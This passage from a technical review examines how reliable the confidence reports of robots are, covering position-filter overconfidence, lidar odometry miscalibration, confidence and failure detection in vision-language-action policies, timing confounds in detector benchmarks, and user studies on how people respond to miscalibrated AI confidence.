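*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) proposes a detector that estimates the probability that a region contains no objects. A robot could then report a 60% chance that a shelf is empty, so the operator would know to look again. That probability would need its own calibration, and a network that can't recognize a mug might still assign a high probability of being empty to a shelf with a mug on it.

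### How a position filter becomes overconfident

Position filters can become overconfident because of their mathematics as well as bad sensor data. The basic Kalman filter assumes straight-line relationships, but a robot's turns make the true relationships curved. The extended Kalman filter, a common version for robots, uses linearization, which replaces each curve with a straight line calculated at the current position estimate.

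The approximation can make the filter act as if it had information it never received. A robot that builds a map as it moves measures only where objects are relative to itself, so it cannot determine its absolute heading from what it sees. As the filter revises its estimate, it calculates the straight-line approximations at slightly different points, and they become inconsistent with one another. *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework* (2025) explains that the filter then mistakenly gains information about directions the sensors cannot measure. This false information shrinks the covariance slightly with each update, and after hundreds of updates the covariance may be too small to cover the error. Redesigned filters can largely avoid this problem. In 1,000 simulated runs in *T-ESKF* (2025), several corrected filters reported about the right uncertainty, while the standard filter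 did not.

A larger problem in some systems is that they count related measurements as independent. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, examined filters that estimate a robot's movement from lidar scans. If a filter matches $N$ points to surfaces in its map, assumes an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each, and the surfaces face evenly in all directions, one scan gives a position uncertainty along each axis of

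$$s = \sqrt{\frac{3\sigma^2}{N}}$$

The Fast-LIO2 filter assumed a variance of 0.001 m² per point and matched about 5,700 points. The formula gives an estimated error of 0.7 mm, but the filter's actual error on that track was about 6 cm.

The points in a scan share many of their errors. If the sensor's clock is slightly late or the map has drifted, every point shifts together, and measuring more points does not help. If $N$ points have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a shared error with standard deviation $\tau$, the variance of their average is roughly $\sigma^2/N + \tau^2$, and the second term does not shrink as $N$ grows. Adding such a term separately for each scan still left Fast-LIO2 far too confident for any realistic $\tau$. Rønning and colleagues conclude that the missing uncertainty is mostly in the map, which these filters treat as exact.

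Another weakness of particle filters, described by Sansoni and Tosetti, is that they can end up with only one hypothesis. A particle filter represents the robot's position by many guesses, or particles, and repeatedly copies those that fit the sensor data and drops the rest. Suppose 100 particles are split evenly between two identical bays. The sensor data fit both bays equally well, but random copying makes the split drift until one bay has all the particles. If the filter draws each new particle independently, this takes about 140 rounds on average. Half the time, the particles all end up in the wrong bay, and the operator sees a tight cluster in front of the wrong shelf.

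### Comparing the error with the covariance

The standard consistency check divides the squared position error by the uncertainty that the filter reported. The result is the normalized estimation error squared, or NEES:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbf{e}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the difference between the estimated and true positions. If the filter is consistent, $\varepsilon$ averages 2 for a two-dimensional position, and 95% of its values are below about 6.

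Suppose the robot reports that it is at bay 6, with a standard deviation of 3 cm along the aisle and 2 cm toward the shelf, and the two errors are independent. If it is really 4 cm away along the aisle and 1 cm closer to the shelf, then

$$\varepsilon = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \approx 2.0$$

This is what a consistent filter should produce. If the robot is at bay 7, a meter away, with the same covariance, the first term becomes $(100/3)^2$ and $\varepsilon$ rises to about 1,111, but the ellipse on the operator's map looks the same.

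A single high value can occur by chance, so researchers average the values from many runs. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) gives the formal test. Over 50 independent runs in two dimensions, a consistent filter's average should fall between about 1.5 and 2.6 in 95% of cases. A higher average means the filter is overconfident, and a lower one means its ellipses are too large.

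The check needs the true position, which a working robot doesn't have. Engineers can instead compare each new sensor reading with the filter's prediction, but this may miss overconfidence. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulated a drone-tracking system whose readings were closer to the predictions than the filter's estimated uncertainty implied, which suggests that the estimated uncertainty was too large. Yet the NEES averaged 23.3 instead of 4, so the position and velocity estimates were heavily overconfident.

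Rønning and colleagues offer another check, which compares two filters and does not require knowing the true position. If the filters' estimates differ by 2 cm and their reported variances are 1 and 4 mm², the squared difference is 80 times the combined variance. If differences this large recur over many scans, at least one filter must be overconfident, unless their errors tend to go in opposite directions. Agreement proves little, since both filters could make the same mistake. A robot could run this check during operation, and an operator might find a warning that the two estimates disagree more useful than either filter's uncertainty ellipse.

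### Centimeter uncertainty with a kilometer error

Rønning and colleagues applied these checks to four lidar filters on 67 recorded tracks. On 12 tracks with distinctive surroundings, the filters' typical errors ranged from 9 cm to 2.4 m. The reported variances were too small for these errors by factors of 570 to 6.7 million, so an ellipse drawn from them would need to be about 24 to 2,600 times as wide. The region that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never contained it.

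The other 55 tracks had repetitive or featureless surroundings. Each filter had an average error of at least 5 meters on 21 or more of them. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a filter's error was kilometers while its reported uncertainty was centimeters.

The ellipse gave so little warning because these filters calculate it from the number of matched points, the directions of the surfaces and a fixed noise setting. The mismatch between the scan and the map affects the position estimate but not the reported uncertainty. A small ellipse from such a filter is therefore poor evidence that the position estimate is accurate.

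All four filters were of the same general type, so the figures may not apply to other designs. GLIM, which keeps estimates from several recent scans instead of only the latest, needed its variance increased by a factor of about 30, much less than the others. Its 90% region still contained the true position only 4% of the time. A storeroom robot with a finished map can correct the drift that accumulated in these systems, so its errors may be smaller. But its ellipse would also be too small if its software treated thousands of related points as independent.

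### What recalibration can repair

Isotonic regression, a common way to recalibrate a detector, fits a rising step curve from the original score to the observed share of correct boxes. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues found that this simple correction beat a detector specially trained for calibration by more than 7 percentage points. They also criticized earlier tests for ignoring missed objects and for measuring accuracy and calibration on different sets of boxes.

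Similar corrections can improve uncertainty estimates for an object's position. In *Can We Trust You?*, Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) greatly improved the uncertainty estimates of a lidar detector for cars by recalibrating them.

The correction needs enough labeled data. To measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, engineers need roughly 250 independent boxes with similar scores. They need that many again for each lighting condition or object type on which the detector behaves differently. For example, a correction fitted only to daytime images may be wrong at night.

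Even good recalibration leaves the detector itself unchanged. It can change a mug's score from 0.9 to 0.6, but it can't add a box for a mug the detector missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to improve calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It adds that a threshold chosen on familiar images doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

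For localization, engineers can multiply the covariance by a constant so that the average NEES matches its expected value. This does not correct the shape of the ellipse, and it handles rare large errors badly. If the robot were actually at the next bay, one meter from its estimated position, a 95% ellipse would need a standard deviation of about 41 cm along the aisle to include it. The ellipse would then reach the neighboring bays at every stop, even when the estimate was only 3 cm off, and operators would soon have reason to ignore it.

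A better fix is to let the reported uncertainty vary with the situation. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) does this for a legged robot by learning how much to rely on each foot contact, instead of treating each foot as either in contact or not. In simulated dance motions, its reported uncertainty matched its actual errors more closely than the simpler filters' uncertainty matched theirs.

### SPIRIT's comparison of uncertainty methods

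Lee and colleagues compared three ways for SPIRIT to estimate its uncertainty when aligning a 3D scan with the digital model of the site. They simulated scans from 1,200 viewpoints in each of four work areas and kept a fifth of the viewpoints for testing. To imitate failures, they added the same kind of noise as in their user study.

A Gaussian process, which gives higher uncertainty when a scan is unlike the training data, performed best overall. The main measure was the negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes large errors made with high confidence. Evidential learning, which trains the network to output its own uncertainty, made the alignment less accurate. Conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from past examples, did not improve the uncertainty estimates.

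The poor result for conformal prediction is unsurprising, because the version tested used the same bounds for every scan. Such bounds can be right on average in familiar conditions, but they stay the same when a scan is corrupted, so they give SPIRIT no basis for switching off its guidance and give an operator no warning that something has changed.

The test favored methods that detect unusual data, because the corrupted scans looked quite unlike the training examples. Lee and colleagues list symmetry and too little overlap between scans as other common causes of failure, but they simulated neither and relied on dividing the site into work areas to limit both. The experiment therefore does not show that any of the three methods would report high uncertainty if a scan were matched to the wrong one of two identical bays.

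## How reliable is the confidence of learned robot policies?

A learned policy's confidence mostly reflects certainty about its next movement, so it can stay high after the attempt has failed. Simple corrections bring average confidence closer to the success rate, and newer methods distinguish many failing attempts from successful ones in simulation. Results on physical robots are scarcer and weaker. Some of the methods' apparent ability to warn of failure early comes from tests that let failing attempts run longer than successful ones.

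### Getting a number out of a policy

Zollo and Zemel use the average probability of the chosen tokens as the robot's confidence in token-based VLAs, but what the tokens represent differs between models. In OpenVLA, each of seven tokens sets one dimension of the movement. UniVLA picks four tokens, each from a set of 16, and a decoder turns all four together into a movement, so no single probability corresponds to the gripper or the wrist. Averaging the probabilities gave the lowest calibration error across four models overall, but using the lowest token probability worked better for MolmoAct, and using the highest did for UniVLA.

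Many newer VLAs don't produce token probabilities. They use flow matching, in which the network starts with a plan made of random numbers and turns it into a usable one over several small steps. At each step it outputs a velocity (the direction and amount by which to change the plan) rather than a probability.

Engineers can instead measure how much the policy's planned actions vary or how familiar its internal features are. These features are the numbers its network computes while turning a camera image into movement. To convert either score into a chance of success, engineers need a set of past attempts with known outcomes.

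### Calibration error and Brier score

To calculate expected calibration error, researchers sort $N$ attempts by confidence and split them into $M$ groups. If group $m$ contains $n_m$ attempts, with average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and success rate $\text{acc}_m$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

The Brier score compares each attempt's confidence $c_i$ with its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

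$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose again that the robot tries to lift the mug ten times and succeeds six times. The table adds a third score, C, to the two from the earlier example.

| | Confidence in the six successes | Confidence in the four failures | Calibration error | Brier score |
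|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Score B | 95% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Score C | 90% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.02 |

For score C, the successes form one group with a gap of 0.1 and the failures form another with a gap of 0.2. The calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.2² ≈ 0.02. Score C is far more useful to an operator than score A but has a higher calibration error, so the Brier score and AUROC also matter.

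### Confidence before the first movement

Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. They ran each model on four suites and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three, which makes 22 combinations of model and suite. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 starting arrangements each, or 500 attempts. They recorded the robot's confidence before it moved.

The table below shows some of their results. The last column, calculated from the success rate $p$, gives the Brier score $p(1-p)$ of always predicting $p$.

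| Model and suite | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, LIBERO-10 | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

OpenVLA did worst on LIBERO-10, where it failed almost half the time. The figures are consistent with an average stated confidence of about 91%. UniVLA, by contrast, succeeded 97% of the time, so the gap of 16 percentage points between its confidence and its success rate must come mostly from underconfidence.

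OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on suites where they succeeded more often, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest that training ties token probabilities to movements more directly in OpenVLA and MolmoAct than in the other two models.

In all 22 combinations, the constant guess would have had a lower Brier score than the policy's own confidence. The comparison favors the constant guess a little, because it uses a success rate that nobody knew beforehand. But Zollo and Zemel similarly found that the Brier score generally changed little when they replaced every confidence score with the average for its model and suite. So before the robot moves, an operator can learn very little about which attempt will fail from differences in token probability between attempts.

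### Sure of the next movement after the task is lost

Zollo and Zemel tested whether confidence becomes more accurate as the robot gets a closer look at the object. They followed OpenVLA and one of its compressed versions through three suites. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the attempt, then leveled off or got worse. The difference in average confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be largest near the midpoint and to shrink toward the end.

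The late decline occurs because token probabilities measure how strongly the network favors the next movement, not how likely the task is to succeed. A robot that has dropped the mug may still have one obvious next movement, such as raising its empty gripper. The network gives that movement a high probability, so the confidence score is high even though the chance of success is close to zero.

This is a serious problem when an operator takes over after a failure, because the latest reading is least trustworthy then. In the driving experiments, the display was most alarming when the driver had to take over, but a display of token probabilities could be back at a reassuring level by the time the operator takes over. The operator would probably learn more from a graph of the whole attempt, where a dip in confidence halfway through would still be visible and might show when the trouble began.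 Such a graph still needs to be tested with operators.

Averaging all the confidence readings so far is another way to take early low readings into account. It improved the Brier score throughout the attempt and separated failures from successes better, but generally made calibration error worse. Near the end, almost all the attempts with the lowest averages failed, even though those averages were still high. An operator could use the average to compare attempts, but not as a reliable probability of success.

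Zollo and Zemel also sketched a monitor for a robot that puts a wine bottle on a rack. It would stop the robot if confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper was close to an object or touching one. This rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over in one attempt, but it would also have interrupted a grasp in an attempt that succeeded. The sketch is only an illustration, since the researchers took the thresholds from the same attempts and did not build anything to measure the distance to objects.

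### Rewording the instruction and rescaling each dimension

A policy's confidence can change with the wording of an instruction even when the meaning stays the same. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction, with changes such as "lift" for "pick up". They averaged the policy's confidence across these versions, but the robot acted on the original wording.

| Model and suite | Calibration error, original wording | Calibration error, average of 20 versions |
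|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 |

Averaging reduced OpenVLA's error by 24–40%. Its Brier score on the Spatial suite fell only from 0.150 to 0.145, so averaging made the typical confidence more accurate but did little to identify which attempts would fail. The other models improved little or not at all.

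The rewording also affected the robot's plans. OpenVLA's first movement under a new wording exactly matched the original in only 10–43% of cases, depending on the suite, although most differences were small.

A second correction deals with the separate dimensions of a movement. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, perhaps because the training data contain many more examples of some movements than of others. Zollo and Zemel therefore fitted a separate curve to each one. If $p_d$ is the probability of the chosen token in dimension $d$, the corrected confidence is

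$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d p_d + \beta_d)}}$$

The correction uses the outcomes of past attempts to fit $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ separately for each action dimension $d$. Compared with fitting a single curve to the overall score, this reduced calibration error by almost 20% in some cases. Fitting required outcomes from 100 attempts per task suite, which a team could collect on a physical robot. The correction doesn't work for UniVLA or NORA because their tokens do not correspond to separate action dimensions.

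### Counting familiar moments

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of success from how familiar a policy's internal features are, so it also works for flow-matching policies. It uses random numbers to count how often similar features occurred in successful demonstrations.

For each moment in the demonstrations, the software draws 64 random values, each either +1 or −1. A small network then learns to predict these values from the policy's features. If a moment is unlike any other, the network can memorize its values. If $n$ moments look alike, the best prediction $q$ is the average of their values, in which the positive and negative ones largely cancel. On average, its size is

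$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{64}\lVert q\rVert^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

The network's output is 0.25 for four similar moments and 0.01 for a hundred, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar situation. The count is only approximate for a situation the network has never seen, because the output then depends on how the network generalizes.

The network also receives the number of steps since the attempt began, because an open gripper, for example, is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. Finally, a curve fitted to a small set of attempts with known outcomes converts the score into a probability.

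Huang and colleagues compared methods at the midpoint of simulated attempts by π0.5, a flow-matching VLA that succeeded about 91% of the time.

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess at the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Simple statistical model trained on successes and failures | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

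The constant guess had by far the lowest calibration error but could not identify any failures. VLAConf was less well calibrated but much better at ranking attempts by risk. An operator choosing which of several robots to watch needs that ranking more than good calibration.

The results were weaker in 151 attempts by a physical robot arm. The last column again shows a constant guess, calculated from the success counts.

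| Task | Successes | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

These numbers give little support for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the score remains informative on a physical robot. On every task, a constant guess would have done at least slightly better than the score, and for the towel even guessing 50% every time would have. The samples are small, and the score may still have ranked the attempts usefully, but this is hard to tell because the study reports no AUROC for them.

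### Handing over to another policy

Huang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested assistance in simulation. π0.5 made 300 attempts at ten tasks. In some attempts, a stronger policy took over for up to four short sequences of actions and then returned control.

| Which attempts received help | Share helped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 88.7% |
| Those VLAConf rated riskiest | 10% | 94.7% |
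| Those VLAConf rated riskiest | 30% | 92.0% |
| Random choice | 9% | 89.7% |
| Any still running at a fixed time | 27% | 94.0% |
| All | 100% | 92.3% |

Helping with just 30 attempts produced 18 more successes, and helping with more attempts did not improve on that. The stronger policy succeeded 97.7% of the time when it did the whole task itself, but only 92.3% of attempts succeeded when it briefly took over in every one. Some of those attempts might have succeeded if control had not switched at a bad moment.

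The helper was another policy, which could act immediately, whereas a person would first have to work out what was going on. The researchers also chose the attempts afterwards, ranking complete recordings by their highest risk score. A working robot would have to decide without seeing the rest of the attempt, so the 94.7% is probably optimistic for live use.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

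Many recent failure detectors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction. In the simplest version, engineers collect $n$ successful attempts, note the highest risk score in each and sort these values. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, they use the $k$-th lowest value as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 20 successful attempts and a target of 10%, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the second-highest value. The highest score of a new successful attempt is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 positions below, between, or above the old values. Two of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or about 9.5%.

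This guarantee covers only false alarms during successful attempts, so a detector can satisfy it and still miss every failure. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the sets of attempts the engineers could have collected. With 20 attempts, there is about a 7% chance that the threshold will be so low that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 20%. With 10 attempts, engineers can't guarantee a rate below 1 in 11.

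The argument also requires the new attempts to resemble the old ones. If someone rearranges the storeroom or changes the lighting, even successful attempts may look unfamiliar and produce higher scores, and the guarantee no longer holds. A policy is also more likely to need help under these conditions.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare a detector for such changes. It predicts failure from a policy's internal features, using a threshold that varies during an attempt. They reran the policy with extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions, and used these attempts to train the detector and set its threshold. They acknowledge that this does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in other ways.

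The detector was tested on a physical arm with unfamiliar objects, clutter and different lighting. The table shows F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 is high only if most alarms are correct and most failures trigger an alarm.

| Policy | Original detector | SAFECAST | Alarm on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The added attempts helped with both policies. With π0, however, the detector had a lower F1 score at every threshold setting than raising an alarm on every attempt would. One reason is that about 58% of the π0 attempts failed, so constant alarms score well on F1 even though they would be useless to an operator. Another may be that only 23 successful attempts were available to set the π0 threshold.

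Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that the area under the curve rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0. These areas cover only part of the curve, so a value of 0.5 does not indicate chance performance, and they cannot be compared with the AUROC values for VLAConf.

### Disagreement inside a flow policy

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, detect failures by comparing two copies of a flow-matching policy. They fine-tune both copies on the same data in a different random order. As one copy turns random numbers into a plan, they compare its velocity $v^{(1)}$ with the velocity $v^{(2)}$ that the other copy would have chosen at the same point:

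$$u \propto \sum_{s} \frac{s}{1-s}\left\lVert v^{(1)}_s - v^{(2)}_s\right\rVert^2$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 toward 1 as the plan takes shape, so disagreement about a nearly finished plan counts the most.

The researchers tested this on a physical arm that placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls, and put a toy brick in a drawer. They added unfamiliar background objects and set each threshold from ten successful attempts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for chance. Using four copies raised it to 0.78 but added about a quarter of a second to each decision, compared with 0.09 seconds for two.

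The detector's balanced accuracy averaged 0.72 across simulation and the physical robot, and it raised no alarm in 81% of successful attempts. If both figures cover the same tests, it caught about 63% of failures. Römer and colleagues call their score well calibrated, but by that they mean that a policy succeeds less often on tasks where the score is higher.

In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) do not need a second copy. They estimate which other weights in the network's last layer would fit the training data, then calculate how those weights would change the finished plan.

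An earlier method, BayesDiff, attempts the same calculation but treats the weights as if they changed at random between steps. Suppose uncertain weights add an error with standard deviation $\sigma/T$ to the plan in each of $T$ steps. If the errors were independent, their total variance would be

$$T\left(\frac{\sigma}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

If the errors in each step are treated as independent, their total variance shrinks toward zero as the steps get smaller. But the same weights produce every step, so the errors add up to $\sigma$ and the variance stays at $\sigma^2$. Lidar filters similarly become overconfident when they treat related measurements as independent. In three simulated tasks, BayesDiff estimated only 6–23% of the variance that the researchers measured by trying thousands of different weights. Their own method came within 0.2% of the measured variance.

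A more accurate variance does not necessarily give a better warning of failure. The researchers tested failure detection on nine other simulated tasks with success rates between 30% and 70%, using 20 attempts per task to set the threshold. The better of their two versions had an accuracy of 0.794, the highest among the methods that need only one trained policy. Each estimate took 1.85 seconds on a data-center graphics processor, and every alternative took at least half a second. That delay is acceptable when the robot has stopped, but slow for warning of an imminent collision.

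### How late the alarms come

In those nine tasks, the alarm came on average after 47% of the maximum time for an attempt, or about 28 seconds into a 60-second limit. Römer and colleagues report a time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for failures caught later. The difference between this and their unweighted accuracy implies that their alarm came on average at roughly 40% of the limit.

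Neither number shows how much warning an operator would get. Both are measured from the start of the attempt, but the operator needs to know how long before the mistake the alarm sounds. If a robot drops a mug at 20 seconds and raises an alarm at 28, the alarm comes too late to prevent the failure. To measure warning time, someone would have to mark when each attempt went wrong.

### How much a clock can predict

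*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a failure detector's apparent success comes from elapsed time. Researchers usually end an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing one continue until a time limit. Long attempts are therefore likely to be failures, so a detector can identify them from elapsed time alone, without any sensor data.

Suppose 90% of successful attempts finish within 200 steps and every failure runs for 300. An alarm at step 200 catches all the failures and interrupts only 10% of the successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.95. In general, if $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ are the shares of successful and failed attempts that have ended by step $\tau$, the best possible clock has a balanced accuracy of

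$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_\tau\left[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\right]\right)$$

Calculating this limit requires only the lengths of the attempts. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of attempts.

The researchers then set a clock's threshold using the same procedure as for FIPER, a 2025 failure detector that monitors a policy's observations and actions. The last column excludes attempts that had ended by a quarter of the maximum length and counts only alarms before that point, so a clock would score exactly 0.5.

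| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER at a quarter of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Stacking | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| PushT | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| PushChair | 0.97 | 1.00 | too few attempts |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. The clock never did significantly better on time-weighted accuracy, because its alarms came late. FIPER did better than chance on some tasks when the comparison was limited to attempts still in progress, so it detects something besides elapsed time. But its advantage over chance was much smaller than its overall accuracy suggests.

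Li and colleagues confirmed the cause in a controlled experiment with 816 new simulated attempts by a VLA called GR00T N1.7. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every attempt lasted equally long and 0.965 when successful attempts ended at the moment of success, although the robot's behavior was the same in both cases.

The researchers also tested how much camera images improve a failure detector that already uses the time and the robot's positions and actions. In 1,248 attempts at two tasks, images raised AUROC by 0.0035, less than the 0.02 the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest gain that would matter in practice. The robot's actions came from a policy that uses the camera, so they already carried some visual information. The test covered one way of processing the images and does not show that cameras are useless for detecting failures.

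Task difficulty can inflate results too. In one published set covering ten LIBERO tasks, predicting failure only from which task the robot was attempting gave an AUROC of 0.843. A detector tested on many tasks at once can therefore score well by identifying the hard tasks, without detecting when a particular attempt goes wrong.

The audit did not cover VLAConf, but the same concern applies to it. Huang and colleagues define the midpoint of a successful attempt as half the time to its first success. If the midpoint of a failed attempt is half its full length, it would usually come later, so the score would cover more steps. The score is the highest value so far, so it cannot fall as an attempt continues, and the network also receives the step number. With OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, on one suite, the Brier score improved from 0.089 before the first movement to 0.007 at the midpoint.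 A result that close to perfect needs to be compared with a predictor that uses only elapsed time. Testing every attempt after the same number of steps would show how much of the 0.876 AUROC remains.

Both detectors for flow policies can raise an alarm at any point in an attempt, so elapsed time may have increased their accuracy too. It would be harder for a detector that used only elapsed time to match their time-weighted accuracies, which were 0.64 for the single-policy method on the nine tasks and 0.60 on average for the two copies. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.5 on that measure.

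An interface could still usefully show operators how long the current attempt has lasted beside the usual time for that task, which requires no new sensor or model. But a timer can't warn of a mistake in the first few seconds, because the elapsed time isn't unusual until most successful attempts would have finished.

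## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

People usually trust a displayed confidence score. In experiments with scores deliberately set too high or too low, most participants didn't notice, and they gained much less from the machine's advice than people who saw accurate scores. Warning people about the error made them more cautious but no more accurate, although practice with immediate feedback did help. Most of these experiments used pictures or forecasts instead of robots, so they are better evidence of how people react to a wrong score than of how much harm it does in a handover.

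### Two wrong readings at the shelf

In the earlier example, the robot is parked at bay 7 instead of bay 6, with a small position ellipse and a low detection score. If the interface marks the position green, the operator may search the image for a mug that isn't there, then steer the arm by hand into a shelf upright.

The green mark deserves very little weight. In *BINDER*'s trials, navigation caused 6 of the 18 failures that came before the robot held the object, so an operator might begin by giving a wrong position a one-in-three chance. If the ellipse is small in 95% of stops where the position is right and in 90% of stops where it is wrong, that chance becomes

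$$\frac{0.90 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.90 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.95 \times \tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 0.32$$

An operator who treats the green mark as proof will therefore rule out the true cause about a third of the time.

Now suppose the robot is at the right bay and has correctly boxed the mug, but dim light has lowered the detection score to 0.35. The real problem is that the mug is lying on its side. The operator spends the first seconds comparing the box with the image and finds nothing wrong. If the robot is standing still, the check only delays the task, but a three-second check would use over 40% of the seven seconds that drivers had in the heartbeat experiment. After a few such checks, the operator may also start ignoring the score, even when it is right.

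### A ten-point error

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practiced on ten photos and then judged 30 more, without learning whether any answer was correct.

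Only 26% of those who saw inflated scores recognized them as too high, and 29% of those who saw deflated scores recognized them as too low. The three groups trusted the AI about equally. A second experiment, with 126 participants, added two kinds of help during practice. Participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and learned whether each answer was correct.

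In the table, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. The last column shows how much the AI's advice improved accuracy.

| Average confidence shown | Warning and feedback in practice? | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
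| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Without the help, people lost roughly two-fifths of the benefit when the displayed confidence was off by an average of ten points in either direction. That is a small error for a robot policy, since OpenVLA's confidence on its hardest task suite differed from its success rate by 38 points.

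With the help, about three-quarters of participants now recognized that the scores were too high or too low, but accuracy did not improve significantly in any group. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and the two changes roughly canceled out. They also trusted the AI's answers less, although it was right as often as before.

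The warning's wording may have contributed to this overcorrection. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the warning about underconfidence exaggerated the gap by the same amount and people still didn't use the AI more. An operator would probably do better with a corrected number than with a wrong number and a warning.

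A wrong score can also affect how people judge their own answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their answers moved toward the AI's displayed confidence. When the AI acted as an adviser, people who were worse at judging their own accuracy tended to make less accurate final decisions, though the correlation was weak (−0.215). At the shelf, an operator who sees mostly green marks might also become too sure of their own diagnosis.

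Overconfidence can sometimes improve results. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which inflated confidence improved people's accuracy with AI advice. Inflation could help when people would otherwise ignore advice that is better than their own judgment. This is a poor reason to inflate a robot's confidence, because a high score encourages the operator to leave a failing robot alone.

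### Learning to correct the score

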